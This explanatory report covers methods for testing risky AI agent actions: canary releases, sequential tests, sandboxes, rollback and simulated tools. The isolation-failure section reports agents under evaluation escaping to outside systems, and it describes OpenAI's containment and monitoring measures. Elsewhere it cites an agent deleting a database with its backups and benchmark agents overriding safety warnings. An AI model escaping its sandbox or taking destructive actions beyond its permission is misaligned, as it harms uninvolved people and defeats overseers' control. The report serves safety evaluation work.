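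*Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes how internet streaming companies first release a new version of their application to a tiny, randomly selected group of users. If the new version performs worse, for instance by producing more errors, they halt the release and return to the previous one.

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how the streaming company Netflix compares a new version of its software with the old one. Netflix randomly assigns one group of users to the new version and another to a copy of the old one. A network fault or a busy evening then affects both groups alike, so any difference beyond chance must come from the software. Netflix needs such tests because no internal test environment fully reproduces real use.

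The support company should assign each account, not each session, to either the old agent or the new one. Otherwise a thief whom the old agent turned away could start another session and reach the new agent.

The company also has to decide what to compare. Netflix measures how long a title takes to start after the viewer presses play. Lindon and colleagues point out that the average delay can stay the same while a few viewers wait much longer, so they compare the whole distribution of delays. Similarly, average customer satisfaction could rise after the support agent's release even though a few customers lost their accounts.

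### Checking the results as they arrive

A company that wants to catch a fault early checks the results repeatedly. Ordinary statistical tests do not account for this repetition. A test's 5% false-alarm rate holds only if the analyst runs it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. With ten equally spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Lindon and colleagues saw Netflix developers repeat tests this way and then search for faults that did not exist.

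The solution is a sequential test, whose margin of error is wide enough to be valid across all the checks together. The company rolls back as soon as every value within the margin means the new version is worse. It accepts the new version as soon as the margin rules out any worsening larger than a tolerance set in advance. Until then, the canary continues. In one Netflix release, a bug stopped titles from playing on some devices, and the test detected it in 11 seconds. In another, titles started more slowly, and the test detected this in 65 seconds. Netflix's earlier tests would have needed 30 minutes or more.

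The test was fast because Netflix has a huge number of viewers and the faults affected many of them. The test is designed for measurements of any kind, which makes it inefficient for rare events. Even if the company saw no harm, it would need about 34 million sessions in each group to conclude that the new support agent's harm rate was less than 0.001 above the old one's.

A rule designed for rare harms needs far fewer sessions. The company starts a score at 1. It multiplies the score by 5 after each session that ends in harm and by 0.996 after each session that does not, and it rolls back if the score ever reaches 20. The multipliers compare how likely each result would be at 5 harms per 1,000 sessions and at 1 per 1,000. For an agent exactly at the limit, the changes cancel out on average:

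0.001 × 5 + 0.999 × 0.996 ≈ 1.

The average score therefore stays at 1 however long the canary runs. A score that is never negative and averages 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, even if the company checks after every session. Three harms within about the first 460 sessions would trigger a rollback, and so would four within about the first 860. An agent that caused 5 harms per 1,000 sessions would trigger a rollback after four or five harms on average.

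The company could instead pause after the first harm and find out what happened. This is often sensible when each harm is serious, but it will also interrupt the release of many agents that are well within the limit.

### Widening in stages

If the canary goes well, the company gives the new version to more users. LinkedIn uses stages of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes software that tests each day whether the next stage would be too risky. To measure that risk, the software multiplies the size of the change in a measurement by the share of users affected and the share of traffic in the next stage. It counts each share as at least a set minimum, so that a very bad effect on a few people still matters.

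LinkedIn set the error rates to favour speed. When the risk is too high, the software may wrongly recommend widening the release up to 20% of the time. When the risk is tolerable, it may wrongly hold back at most 1% of the time. If it is still undecided after seven days, it recommends widening. Xu and colleagues accept this because LinkedIn can identify bad changes quickly. A company whose agent deletes accounts should reverse the two error rates and stay at the current stage while the result is undecided.

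Small stages also miss many problems. Xu and colleagues simulated how their software would have handled 484 past experiments. It would have taken 71% of them to the 50% stage and flagged 29% as too risky. Almost half of the flagged experiments would have reached the 25% stage before the software detected a problem.

Xu and colleagues also argue that keeping a release small for a long time can lose more revenue than widening it. If a change lowers revenue by 1%, running it on 10% of traffic for two weeks loses as much as 1.4 days at full traffic and still does not reveal the problem. Running it on 50% for two days loses as much as one day at full traffic, and is enough to detect the drop. For rare harms, as with live exploration, a slower release does not reduce the number of people harmed in getting the same evidence.

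### How many harm-free sessions are enough

A canary release with no harm is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The new support agent causes harm in 1 of every 1,000 sessions on average, so a canary of 1,000 sessions has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of showing none.

To certify the limit with 95% confidence, the company needs enough harm-free sessions that an agent at the limit would have only a 5% chance of producing them. Solving 0.999ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = 2,995, or about 3,000 sessions. An agent at the limit would cause about three harms in that many sessions, so users would be harmed in the course of finding out that it should not pass.

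This test also fails many agents that are safe enough. An agent with half the permitted harm rate would get through 3,000 sessions without harm only 22% of the time. The company can give such agents a better chance by allowing one or two harms and running a longer canary.

| Harms allowed | Sessions needed | Average harms from an agent at the limit | Chance of passing at half the limit | Chance of passing at a tenth of the limit |
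|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3.0 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 4.7 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 6.3 | 39% | 97% |

The company must choose a row before the canary starts. If it starts with the row for no harms and moves down a row each time a harm occurs, it gives an unsafe agent several chances to pass.

In 3,000 sessions, the new agent would meet about 30 disputed accounts and delete about six of them, so the evidence about deletions would come from roughly six cases. A canary covers only the actions that the new agent takes by itself, in situations that happen to arise. If the agent would wipe a company's shared account in one of every 100,000 sessions, a canary of 3,000 sessions has a 3% chance of including such a case. Unlike live exploration, a canary can't make a rare action more common by executing it at random.

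A canary release can reveal harms nobody thought of, because customers may complain about an effect no one had planned to measure.

### Driverless cars and failure-free miles

The same calculation requires much more data for road deaths. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* puts the human benchmark at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover 275 million miles.

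The benchmark comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND. They calculated that demonstrating the reliability of self-driving cars in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. They concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence before release.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since collected much of its evidence while its taxis were in service. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, 89% of them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. That is close to the 275 million miles in the calculation, but that figure applies only if no one is killed over the whole distance.

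The record is much more informative about injuries because they are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, fewer than 4 million injury-free miles would be enough. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo puts its cars' rate of injury crashes 82% below that of human drivers and their rate of serious crashes 95% below.

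The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would typically report to the police. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Most of those miles were on city streets, often slow ones, so the result provides little evidence about freeways. The overall reduction also did not hold in Austin, where Waymo was still testing and its crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers.

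### Construction zones on the freeway

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, beginning with selected riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. It already expected some new difficulties. One of its engineering directors said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways and that collisions there are more severe, Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

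The cars then ran into these situations. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in April and May 2026, the cars failed several times to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. Its recall report described cars entering closed work zones more than a dozen times. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, the company resumed freeway rides in July.

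On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

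Hundreds of millions of miles of driving had not shown how the cars would behave in this situation. Knowing that construction might be a problem did not prevent the problem, and the repairs made after May did not fully solve it. Miles driven before a repair also provide little evidence about the behaviour the repair changed. For the same reason, if the support company changes its agent after a harmful deletion, it should restart its count of 3,000 sessions.

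The regulator acted before anyone was hurt because it counted entries into construction zones, which are much more common than collisions in them. The support company can do the same by reviewing every deletion of a disputed account, whether or not the owner complains. In the running example, there are twice as many such deletions as harms, and staff can see each deletion on the day it happens.

### What a rollback cannot undo

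Netflix's viewers lose a few minutes at most before it rolls back a faulty version. The support company can roll back its new agent to stop it from deleting accounts, but that doesn't restore the accounts the agent has already deleted. The company therefore needs to check that it can reverse the agent's actions as well as roll back the software.

How much harm the agent does before a rollback depends on how soon the company hears about the harm. Suppose the company has 100,000 sessions a week and gives the new agent 1% of them in the first week, 5% in the second and 25% in the third. The agent will have harmed about 31 customers by the end of the third week. If owners take three weeks to notice that their accounts are gone, the company will have received no complaints and may be about to release the agent to everyone. Each stage therefore has to last longer than harm takes to become visible.

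A small canary limits the damage only if each action affects just the user in that session. If a deletion can trigger a fault that wipes 20,000 other accounts, most of the people who lose their data will be outside the canary. The company has to restrict what the agent can reach as well as how many users it serves.

### Chosen users and volunteers

Companies often choose their first users instead of drawing them at random. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which could use its hacking skills to secure their own software. This kept the model away from most potential attackers, but it also meant that Anthropic could not learn from these organisations how often the general public would misuse it.

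IBTimes UK's *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways* reports that Waymo's first freeway passengers had already opted in to testing new features. Who volunteers probably matters less for a car than for other products, since a construction zone is equally dangerous whoever is in the back seat.

Suppose the company first releases the support agent to long-standing business customers whose ownership it has verified, and only 0.1% of their sessions involve a dispute. The harm rate among them is 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0001, a tenth of the rate among all customers. The agent would have a 74% chance of completing 3,000 sessions without harm, and the company would then certify the agent for customers on whom it had never been tested.

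A random sample of users can also be misleading if the canary is too short. Xu and colleagues warn that a one-day experiment mostly reflects the behavior of heavy users, so LinkedIn runs the stage that measures a change's effect for at least a week.

### Legal conditions in the European Union

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act sets conditions for testing high-risk AI systems on real people before the systems go on the market. Such systems include software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*.

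AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 141* lists the main safeguards. The company must submit a testing plan to the national authority and, with limited exceptions, register the test in an EU database. It needs the informed consent of the people taking part, except in law enforcement when asking for it would make the test impossible. Competent staff must oversee the test, and vulnerable people need extra protection. A test may last up to six months and can be extended once for the same length. It must also be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

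A support agent is probably not a high-risk system under the Act, but it can illustrate how these conditions would apply. Permanently deleting accounts would not meet the requirement that actions be reversible, but temporarily hiding them could. The rightful owner's consent would be as hard to get as in live exploration, and requiring it would limit the test to volunteers. The company could still randomly assign them to the old or new agent, but the results would describe only people willing to take part.

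The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left Article 60's safeguards unchanged but extended the procedure, which had covered only a list of high-risk uses, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. It also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so companies can already run these tests before the requirements they are meant to check apply.

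A new Article 60a covers another group of products, including cars, aircraft and machinery. Each member state may decide whether to allow real-world tests of AI in these products, and a state that does must first adopt a framework and notify the European Commission. The framework must include many of Article 60's conditions, such as consent and the time limit, but the amendment does not list reversibility among them. A driverless car could hardly meet that condition, since nobody can undo a turn into a construction zone.

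## Executing dangerous actions in an isolated copy

In a canary release, the new agent can harm real users. A sandbox is an isolated copy of the software in which the agent's actions really run but do not affect anyone outside. As long as the isolation holds, the company can carry out a dangerous action as often as it likes.

### Coverage by design

To build a sandbox, the support company copies its software and customer database and replaces outside connections, such as the email service, with dummies. It then sets up the situation it wants to study, such as an account that two people claim. It can let the new agent handle the case, or force the action by calling the delete function itself. Afterwards it inspects the database, discards the copy and starts the next trial from the same saved state. *EvoRiskBench* (2026), a security test for agents that work with a user's files and programs,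 runs each trial in a fresh container (an isolated package of software and files) and destroys it afterwards, so damage from one run cannot affect the next.

The tester chooses the propensity of every action. If the company forces a deletion in each of 1,000 copied disputed accounts, the propensity is 1 and each deletion has a weight of 0.20/1 = 0.2. The weight was 20 when the company explored 1% of disputed cases in live service. With the 1,000 copied accounts, the company would learn how often deletions have a given effect on the software to within about 3 percentage points, compared with about 31 points from ten live deletions.

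Forced deletions don't show how often the agent would choose to delete an account. The tester also picks the situations, so the 1% share of disputed accounts still has to come from the real record.

Quick trials make it possible to look for very rare effects, such as the fault that occurs in one deletion in 100,000. With 300,000 forced deletions, the company has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In *WebHarbor* (2026), a collection of 153 copied websites for testing and training agents, resetting a site takes 6.7 seconds on average. At that speed, 300,000 resets would take 23 days on one machine, or less than six hours on 100. But the copy must include whatever triggers the fault. A fault that occurs only under heavy traffic, for example, will not appear in a sandbox with no other users.

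### Forking a run

The company often wants to know what a deletion does late in a case, after the agent has looked up records and changed settings. It can save the whole state just before that step and make two copies. The agent deletes the account in one copy and hands the case to staff in the other. The copies start out identical, so any difference in the outcome comes from the choice of action or from chance in the later steps.

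*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents on long tasks, uses such forks to study which safeguards prevent harm while letting the agent finish as much of the task as possible. Each fork starts from a recorded run and a saved state, then changes what the agent does, for example by having it ask for approval, narrowing the action's scope or blocking the action.

The simplest way to fork a run is to restore the original files and repeat the recorded commands, which is how Gonuguntla rebuilt software projects almost perfectly. *DeltaBox* (2026) reports that restoring a state this way took 14.2 seconds, about half of it spent repeating earlier actions. Two systems that save a whole virtual machine needed about one second to save a state. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) clones a running container, including its programs, memory, files and internal network connections.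 The clones share memory, and the system copies a piece only when a clone changes it. With a chip-design program, this cut cloning time from 86.5 seconds to 1.03.

Forking repeatedly at the same step has diminishing returns. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) uses forks to train coding agents. Trying two alternatives at each chosen step instead of one raised the signal-to-noise ratio by 21%. The gain would have been 41% if sampling alternatives had been the only source of noise. The support company will usually learn more by forking many different cases than by forking a few repeatedly.

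### What the copy leaves out

Code, files and databases behave in the copy as they do in the original because they are the same software. But the copy contains no customers or real money, and nothing happens in it after the test ends, so no owner tries to log in three weeks later and no bank reverses a payment. The dummy email service may also accept messages that the real one would reject. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) warns against treating a real interface as evidence that results will carry over to deployment. Its example is a real controller connected to an unvalidated model of the machine it controls.

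For the support agent, the sandbox shows that the account is gone, along with its messages and files, and whether a backup restores it. As in a shadow run, the company can judge whether the customer is harmed only from what staff found out about the real dispute, so the sandbox supplies only part of the 50%.

Sandbox results can still tighten the worst-case bound. Suppose the software blocks 300 of the 1,000 forced deletions because those accounts have unpaid invoices. If the new agent is equally likely to delete any disputed account, at most 70% of its deletions can do harm, and the upper bound on its harm rate falls from 0.002 to 0.0014. The company could certify the agent if at least half of the deletions had no lasting effect.

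### Safety benchmarks with real tools

In *OpenAgentSafety*, Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) gave agents real tools in containers: a command line, a file system, a browser, and local copies of services for sharing files, managing code and tracking work. Language models played the agents' colleagues and customers. The researchers wrote 80 tasks by hand, had GPT-4o produce variations, and checked all 356 resulting tasks. In some tasks the user asks for something harmful, and in others a colleague tries to manipulate the agent. Still others are ordinary requests with an easy but unsafe solution, such as deleting critical system files to free disk space.

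A script checked the final state of the files, databases and websites for damage. GPT-4.1 also checked each run for unsafe actions, including ones that failed. The table shows four of the seven models. The two middle columns cover only tasks in which the agent got far enough to face the risk.

| Model | Unsafe according to GPT-4.1 | Damage found by the script | Tasks that failed before the risk arose |
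|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 49% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 52% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 33% | 45% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 32% | 43% |

GPT-4.1 judged o3-mini unsafe far more often than it did Claude Sonnet 4, but the script found less damage from o3-mini. This can happen when an agent tries something harmful and fails, or when the harm is in the wording of a message, which a script cannot detect. In 6% to 15% of tasks, depending on the model tested, the script found damage in a run that GPT-4.1 had labelled safe. Executing the actions therefore exposed harm that GPT-4.1 had missed when reading the transcript.

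Weak agents look safer than they are when they fail early in a task. An agent that cannot download a file has no chance to leak it, but a more capable successor will get that far more often.

Two benchmarks from 2026 tested newer models. *SABER* ran 13 coding models on 716 tasks in containers and scored them partly by how the project's state changed. Even the most advanced models often took harmful actions. *ActBench* compared 15 models within the same agent software on 600 cases. Attack success rates differed by as much as 84 percentage points between models, and performance on ordinary tasks did not reliably predict safety. None of these rates predicts how often models would cause harm in real use, because the researchers chose tasks in which something could go wrong.

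### Copied and live websites

When the software belongs to someone else, the tester has to rebuild it from the outside. For *WebHarbor*, 57 people spent about five months directing coding agents to copy websites and checking the results. The researchers then tested four agents on both the live sites and the copies. All four completed more tasks on the copies, by 4.4 to 18.8 percentage points, and ranked in the same order on both. The researchers attribute the higher scores to the absence of obstacles such as changed content and blocked access. About 22% of the tasks for the live sites were out of date.

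The gaps between the agents did change. GPT-5.1 trailed the best agent by 18.2 points on the live sites but by only 3.8 on the copies. A company could use such copies to choose between agents, but not to estimate their rates on the live sites. Even the matching order is modest evidence, since four agents ranked at random would match it one time in 24.

A copy can also hide dangers. If its delete button did nothing, for example, deletion would appear harmless. The sites in *WebHarbor* reproduce only the pages and functions that the planned tasks need, so an agent that does something unexpected may try to use one that is missing. In a pilot, reviewers found broken or shallow functions, such as unresponsive buttons, in 14 of 26 sites.

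Real sandboxes also take longer than simulated tools. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) say an evaluation takes about 8 hours in a real sandbox and about 15 minutes when a language model invents the tools' responses. Much of the difference probably comes from building the sandbox, since a finished one can reset in seconds. Of the 40 benchmarks they reviewed, only four ran real tools in containers and one used live systems. They found more unsafe behaviour in more realistic tests, but those tests also differ in their tasks, so realism may not be the only cause.

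### Undoing actions in live service

A company can also save a snapshot of a live system just before a risky action and restore it if the action was a mistake. This makes some otherwise irreversible actions easy to try and undo. *Parallax* (2026) proposes taking a snapshot before an agent deletes or overwrites anything. In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025), this kind of protection slowed the agent by 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds per operation.

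In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) give three conditions for undoing an action exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore that state alone, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. They rated 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change anything, they rated 31 as exactly restorable and 115 as irreversible. These draft ratings may be too optimistic, because when Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with AI assistance, he rated 67 as harder to undo than the draft did.

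Restoring a snapshot can erase work that other people have done since it was taken. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file always erased a colleague's later edits. Merging the versions preserved edits to a different paragraph, but a person had to resolve edits to the same line. If the support company restored its whole database to recover one account, it would erase everything its other customers had done since, so it has to save each account separately. It must also reserve the account's username, or someone else may take it before the owner complains.

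Restoring a snapshot cannot undo effects outside the company's systems. If the agent tells a thief the owner's address, the thief still knows it after the account is restored. To undo an action on a cloud service, the software has to send an opposite command, such as shutting down a server that the agent started, but no such command exists for a sent email. A refund may make up for a mistaken payment without undoing all its effects. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that nobody can undo physical harm done by a robot, and that users may monitor their agents less carefully if they can reverse mistakes. Among the systems covered by *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, rollback was the rarest capability, and rollback of outside effects such as payments was rarer still.

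### When isolation fails

The most ordinary failure is a setup mistake. If the copy's delete function still pointed to the live database, the 1,000 forced deletions would harm about 500 customers, compared with about five from exploring 1% of disputed cases. If the chance of such a mistake is above 1%, the sandbox has a higher expected harm than exploration. The company can reduce the risk by first deleting one test account in the sandbox, then checking that the account still exists in the live database.

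Capable agents can also escape a sandbox on their own. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating reached outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated their behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A failure like this affects people unconnected with the test, whereas live exploration confines most of its harm to the company's own customers.

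OpenAI has since tightened its rules. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and teams of its strongest models continuously test the containment. After a model in training gained limited internet access in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI says the stricter security has caused great cost and delays to its research.

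Other rules limit the damage once containment has failed. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary is false, and are otherwise expected to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If that system fails during research on the most advanced models, they cannot produce output until it recovers. These measures can cut short an attack that lasts for days, but they may be too slow to stop an agent like the one at PocketOS, which deleted a database and its backups in nine seconds.

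Stricter isolation also makes tests less realistic. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI's agents now use stored web pages instead of live websites. The company says this is enough for training and most evaluation. An agent can read a stored page, but placing an order on it would not show how the real shop would respond. To test such an action without contacting the shop, the tester has to simulate that response.

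## Simulated tools and environments

A simulated tool is a program or language model that imitates a real tool's responses. If an agent asks to delete an account, it gets a believable reply and continues, but no real account changes. Testers can build one from a description of the real tool, so they can test actions on software they don't own and can't copy. A simulation can also continue past the point where a shadow run has to stop. If the new support agent asks a security question that the old agent never asked, a language model can make up the customer's answer.

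Simulated consequences are only as accurate as the simulator's information about the real system, and that information is usually poorest for actions nobody has taken.

### From a tool call to an invented reply

*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator in which an agent can rehearse a task before using the real tools. When the agent calls a tool, ordinary code first checks that the tool exists and that the call has the right form. A language model then looks for mistakes in meaning, such as "Apple Inc." where the tool expects the stock symbol AAPL. If the call passes, a language model writes a reply in the tool's usual format.

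Finally, a language model updates a written summary of the task so far. If the shopping cart held three apples and the agent removed one, the summary now lists two. The simulator uses this summary in place of the real tool's database when it writes its next reply. In a safety test, the tester may also give the simulator facts that are hidden from the agent, such as who really owns a disputed account.

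Each of these steps can go wrong. In one test, the code caught every mistake of form, but the language models caught only 63% to 71% of the mistakes in meaning, so a call that the real tool would reject can succeed in the simulation. Zhang and colleagues also had a language model judge, from records of the agent's runs, whether the agent had completed its tasks. The model recognised 96.7% of successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones, and 87.5% of failures with both.

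Errors build up because each of the simulator's replies depends on earlier ones. Suppose the support agent deletes an account, but the simulator's summary omits the deletion. When the agent checks its work, the simulator shows the account as still open. The agent may then delete it again or report a fault, and the rest of the run is based on a situation the real software would not have produced.

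ToolEmu, a 2024 system, introduced the use of language models to simulate tools in agent safety tests. According to Li and colleagues, even the safest agent it tested failed 23.9% of the time, and a check of the failures it flagged confirmed 68.8% as real-world risks. A tester looking for problems to investigate can tolerate about one false alarm in three, but the failure rate is harder to interpret. If 68.8% also held for the safest agent, its realistic failure rate would be about 16%, plus any failures missed because the simulator wrongly produced a harmless result.

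### Comparing simulated tools with real ones

The most direct test of a simulator is to give it and the real tool the same call in the same situation. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, did this for Lark, a workplace app for messages and calendars. They took 50 real calls to its tools, half of which had succeeded, and gave the simulator the data each call had started from. A simulator built only from the tools' documentation correctly predicted success or failure in 29 cases (58%), little better than chance. It rejected 13 valid calls and accepted 8 invalid ones.

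Documentation often leaves out a tool's unwritten limits and how it handles errors. To discover these, Wang and colleagues called the real tools from test accounts, sometimes with deliberate mistakes, and had a language model write a program that reproduced the responses. This simulator was right in 47 of 50 cases (94%), but with so few cases, its true accuracy could be from about 83% to 99%. If errors were independent, a simulator with 94% accuracy would have only a 54% chance of getting ten calls in a row right.

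In the sandbox example, the support company's software blocked the deletion of accounts with unpaid invoices. If the documentation does not mention this rule, a simulator built from it will report that those deletions succeeded. The company could discover the rule by trying to delete test accounts, but only if one of them had an unpaid invoice.

Predicting whether a call succeeds is also easier than predicting what it changes. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 400 tool calls from 167 small software systems. For each call, the model received the tool's code and the complete data from before the call, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the data. The researchers ran the code to get the correct answers. The table shows five of the seven models.

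| Model | Data correct when the call changes nothing | Reply correct when the call changes data | Data correct when the call changes data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 76% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 73% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 69% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 | 100% | 64% | 23% |

The other two models often used a different format, so few replies matched, but their predictions of the data were about as poor. Accuracy was 36% to 72% for calls that changed one item and at most 4% for calls that changed five. It was somewhat higher for larger but repetitive changes, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar. Letting the models reason before they answered made little difference overall.

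Some of these errors would not matter in a safety test. A prediction counted as wrong if any item differed, and about a quarter of the failures on calls with three or more changes involved something like a timestamp, which a model can't know without running the code. Other errors were more serious. In one case, four models rejected three valid wildlife observations, three of those models because they treated ordinary latitudes as invalid. In another, a model replied that a task was already complete, although the data it had just received listed the task as in progress.

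Newer models may do better. But the test was easier than most real uses of a simulator, because the models had the tool's code. A tester who has the code can usually run it in a sandbox and doesn't need a language model to predict the result.

### OpenAI's simulated coding tools

Williams and colleagues tried to make simulated tools realistic enough to forecast how a new model would behave in OpenAI's own coding work. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and it can be impractical to rebuild all the outside systems those calls depend on for every run.

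The researchers used about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. They chose them at random from the runs for which they had a complete copy of the code. GPT-5.5 acted as the agent, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools with up to four aids.

| Aid given to the simulator | What it adds | Where it stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| The original run | Repeated calls get the recorded result, and similar calls get a plausible variation | When the new agent takes a very different path |
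| A copy of the code as it stood at the time | The simulator can run commands and return their actual output | When a command needs the network or an outside system |
| A database of calls and responses from other runs | Examples of what a tool's replies look like | When nobody has made a similar call |
| Read-only access to network services | Information about what a live service would have returned | When the agent wants to change something in the service |

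To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same run, in random order. The judge, also based on GPT-5.4, had to pick the real one. Over eight rounds, the researchers alternately improved the simulator's instructions and the judge's. Without the aids, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid also helped on its own.

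In another check, more relevant to forecasting, GPT-5.4 continued its own past runs with simulated tools and misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real runs. This supports using simulated tools to measure an agent's choices, at least in coding work like OpenAI's.

The result is weaker evidence about language models' ability to invent consequences, because two of the aids drew on real systems. The copy of the code produced real output, and the read-only connections gave access to real data. The simulator still had to invent the results of actions that change outside systems, which include many of the most dangerous actions. All four aids would have the limits listed in the table's last column if they were used to simulate the support agent's deletion of a disputed account.

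### Why a convincing reply can be wrong

A judge that reads transcripts can assess only what appears in them. The real delete function might return "Account deleted" whether or not the deletion also removes files that another customer needs. A simulator that returns the same message will convince any judge, and the transcript will contain no sign of the lost files.

Liu and colleagues found many errors of this kind. On calls that changed five items, GLM-5 gave the correct reply 90% of the time but predicted the data correctly only 2% of the time. For four of the models, most wrong predictions about the data came with a correct reply. An agent that reads only the reply has no reason to suspect an error, and neither does someone who reviews the run afterwards.

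Even when the harm does appear in the transcript, a simulator can get its frequency wrong. Suppose an account's owner complains whenever a deletion is harmful. In reality, half of all deletions lead to a complaint, but in the simulator only 10% do. Each simulated run is believable by itself, and without the true rate a judge can't tell simulated runs from real ones. The company would estimate a harm rate of 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.0002, a fifth of the true rate. Statistical methods can correct this error, but they need some real outcomes to compare with the simulated ones.

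In other simulations, the tester decides in advance which actions count as harmful. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, tested 12 agents on 1,072 simulated scenarios, most of them written by a language model. In one, an agent handles building permits. A summary lists all of a building's inspections as passed, but the source records list a fire-safety inspection as pending. The agent reads the records, gives in to a hurried user, and moves the permit to its final stage. The simulated tool marks this as a critical risk because the scenario defines it as one. The run is good evidence that the agent can disregard a warning it has read, but not of how often such a permit leads to an unsafe building.

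The agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs on average, with rates ranging from under 10% to over 80% depending on the model. Jia and colleagues say that their environments cannot fully reproduce the ambiguity of real situations, unreliable tools or the tension between finishing a task and respecting safety limits, so evaluation in real environments is still necessary. They suggest first adding uncertainty and tool failures to the simulation, then moving some scenarios to test versions of real applications. Finally, agents would do limited, monitored real work, with human approval for actions that could have serious consequences. Requiring approval would protect people, but it would also limit the evidence about those actions to the ones people approved, as happened when the support company's staff approved only the clear cases.

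A company should not assume that a ranking of models from one simulation will hold in another. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models similarly.

### Simulators learned from logs

A company can train a simulator on its own logs instead of relying on a general language model. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* does this with a diffusion model, a type of model also used to generate images. The model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until what remains is a prediction of what the agent will see next, such as the web page that follows a click. The prediction is a list of numbers, which an adapter converts into a form the agent can read.

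The agent then chooses an action, the simulator predicts the next observation, and this repeats until the simulator predicts that the task is over. Another part of the simulator predicts the reward at each step. The average total reward over many simulated runs estimates the agent's performance. The model generates each observation as a whole, which avoids a problem with language models that write word by word, where an early wrong word can distort the rest of the observation. Errors can still carry over from one step to the next.

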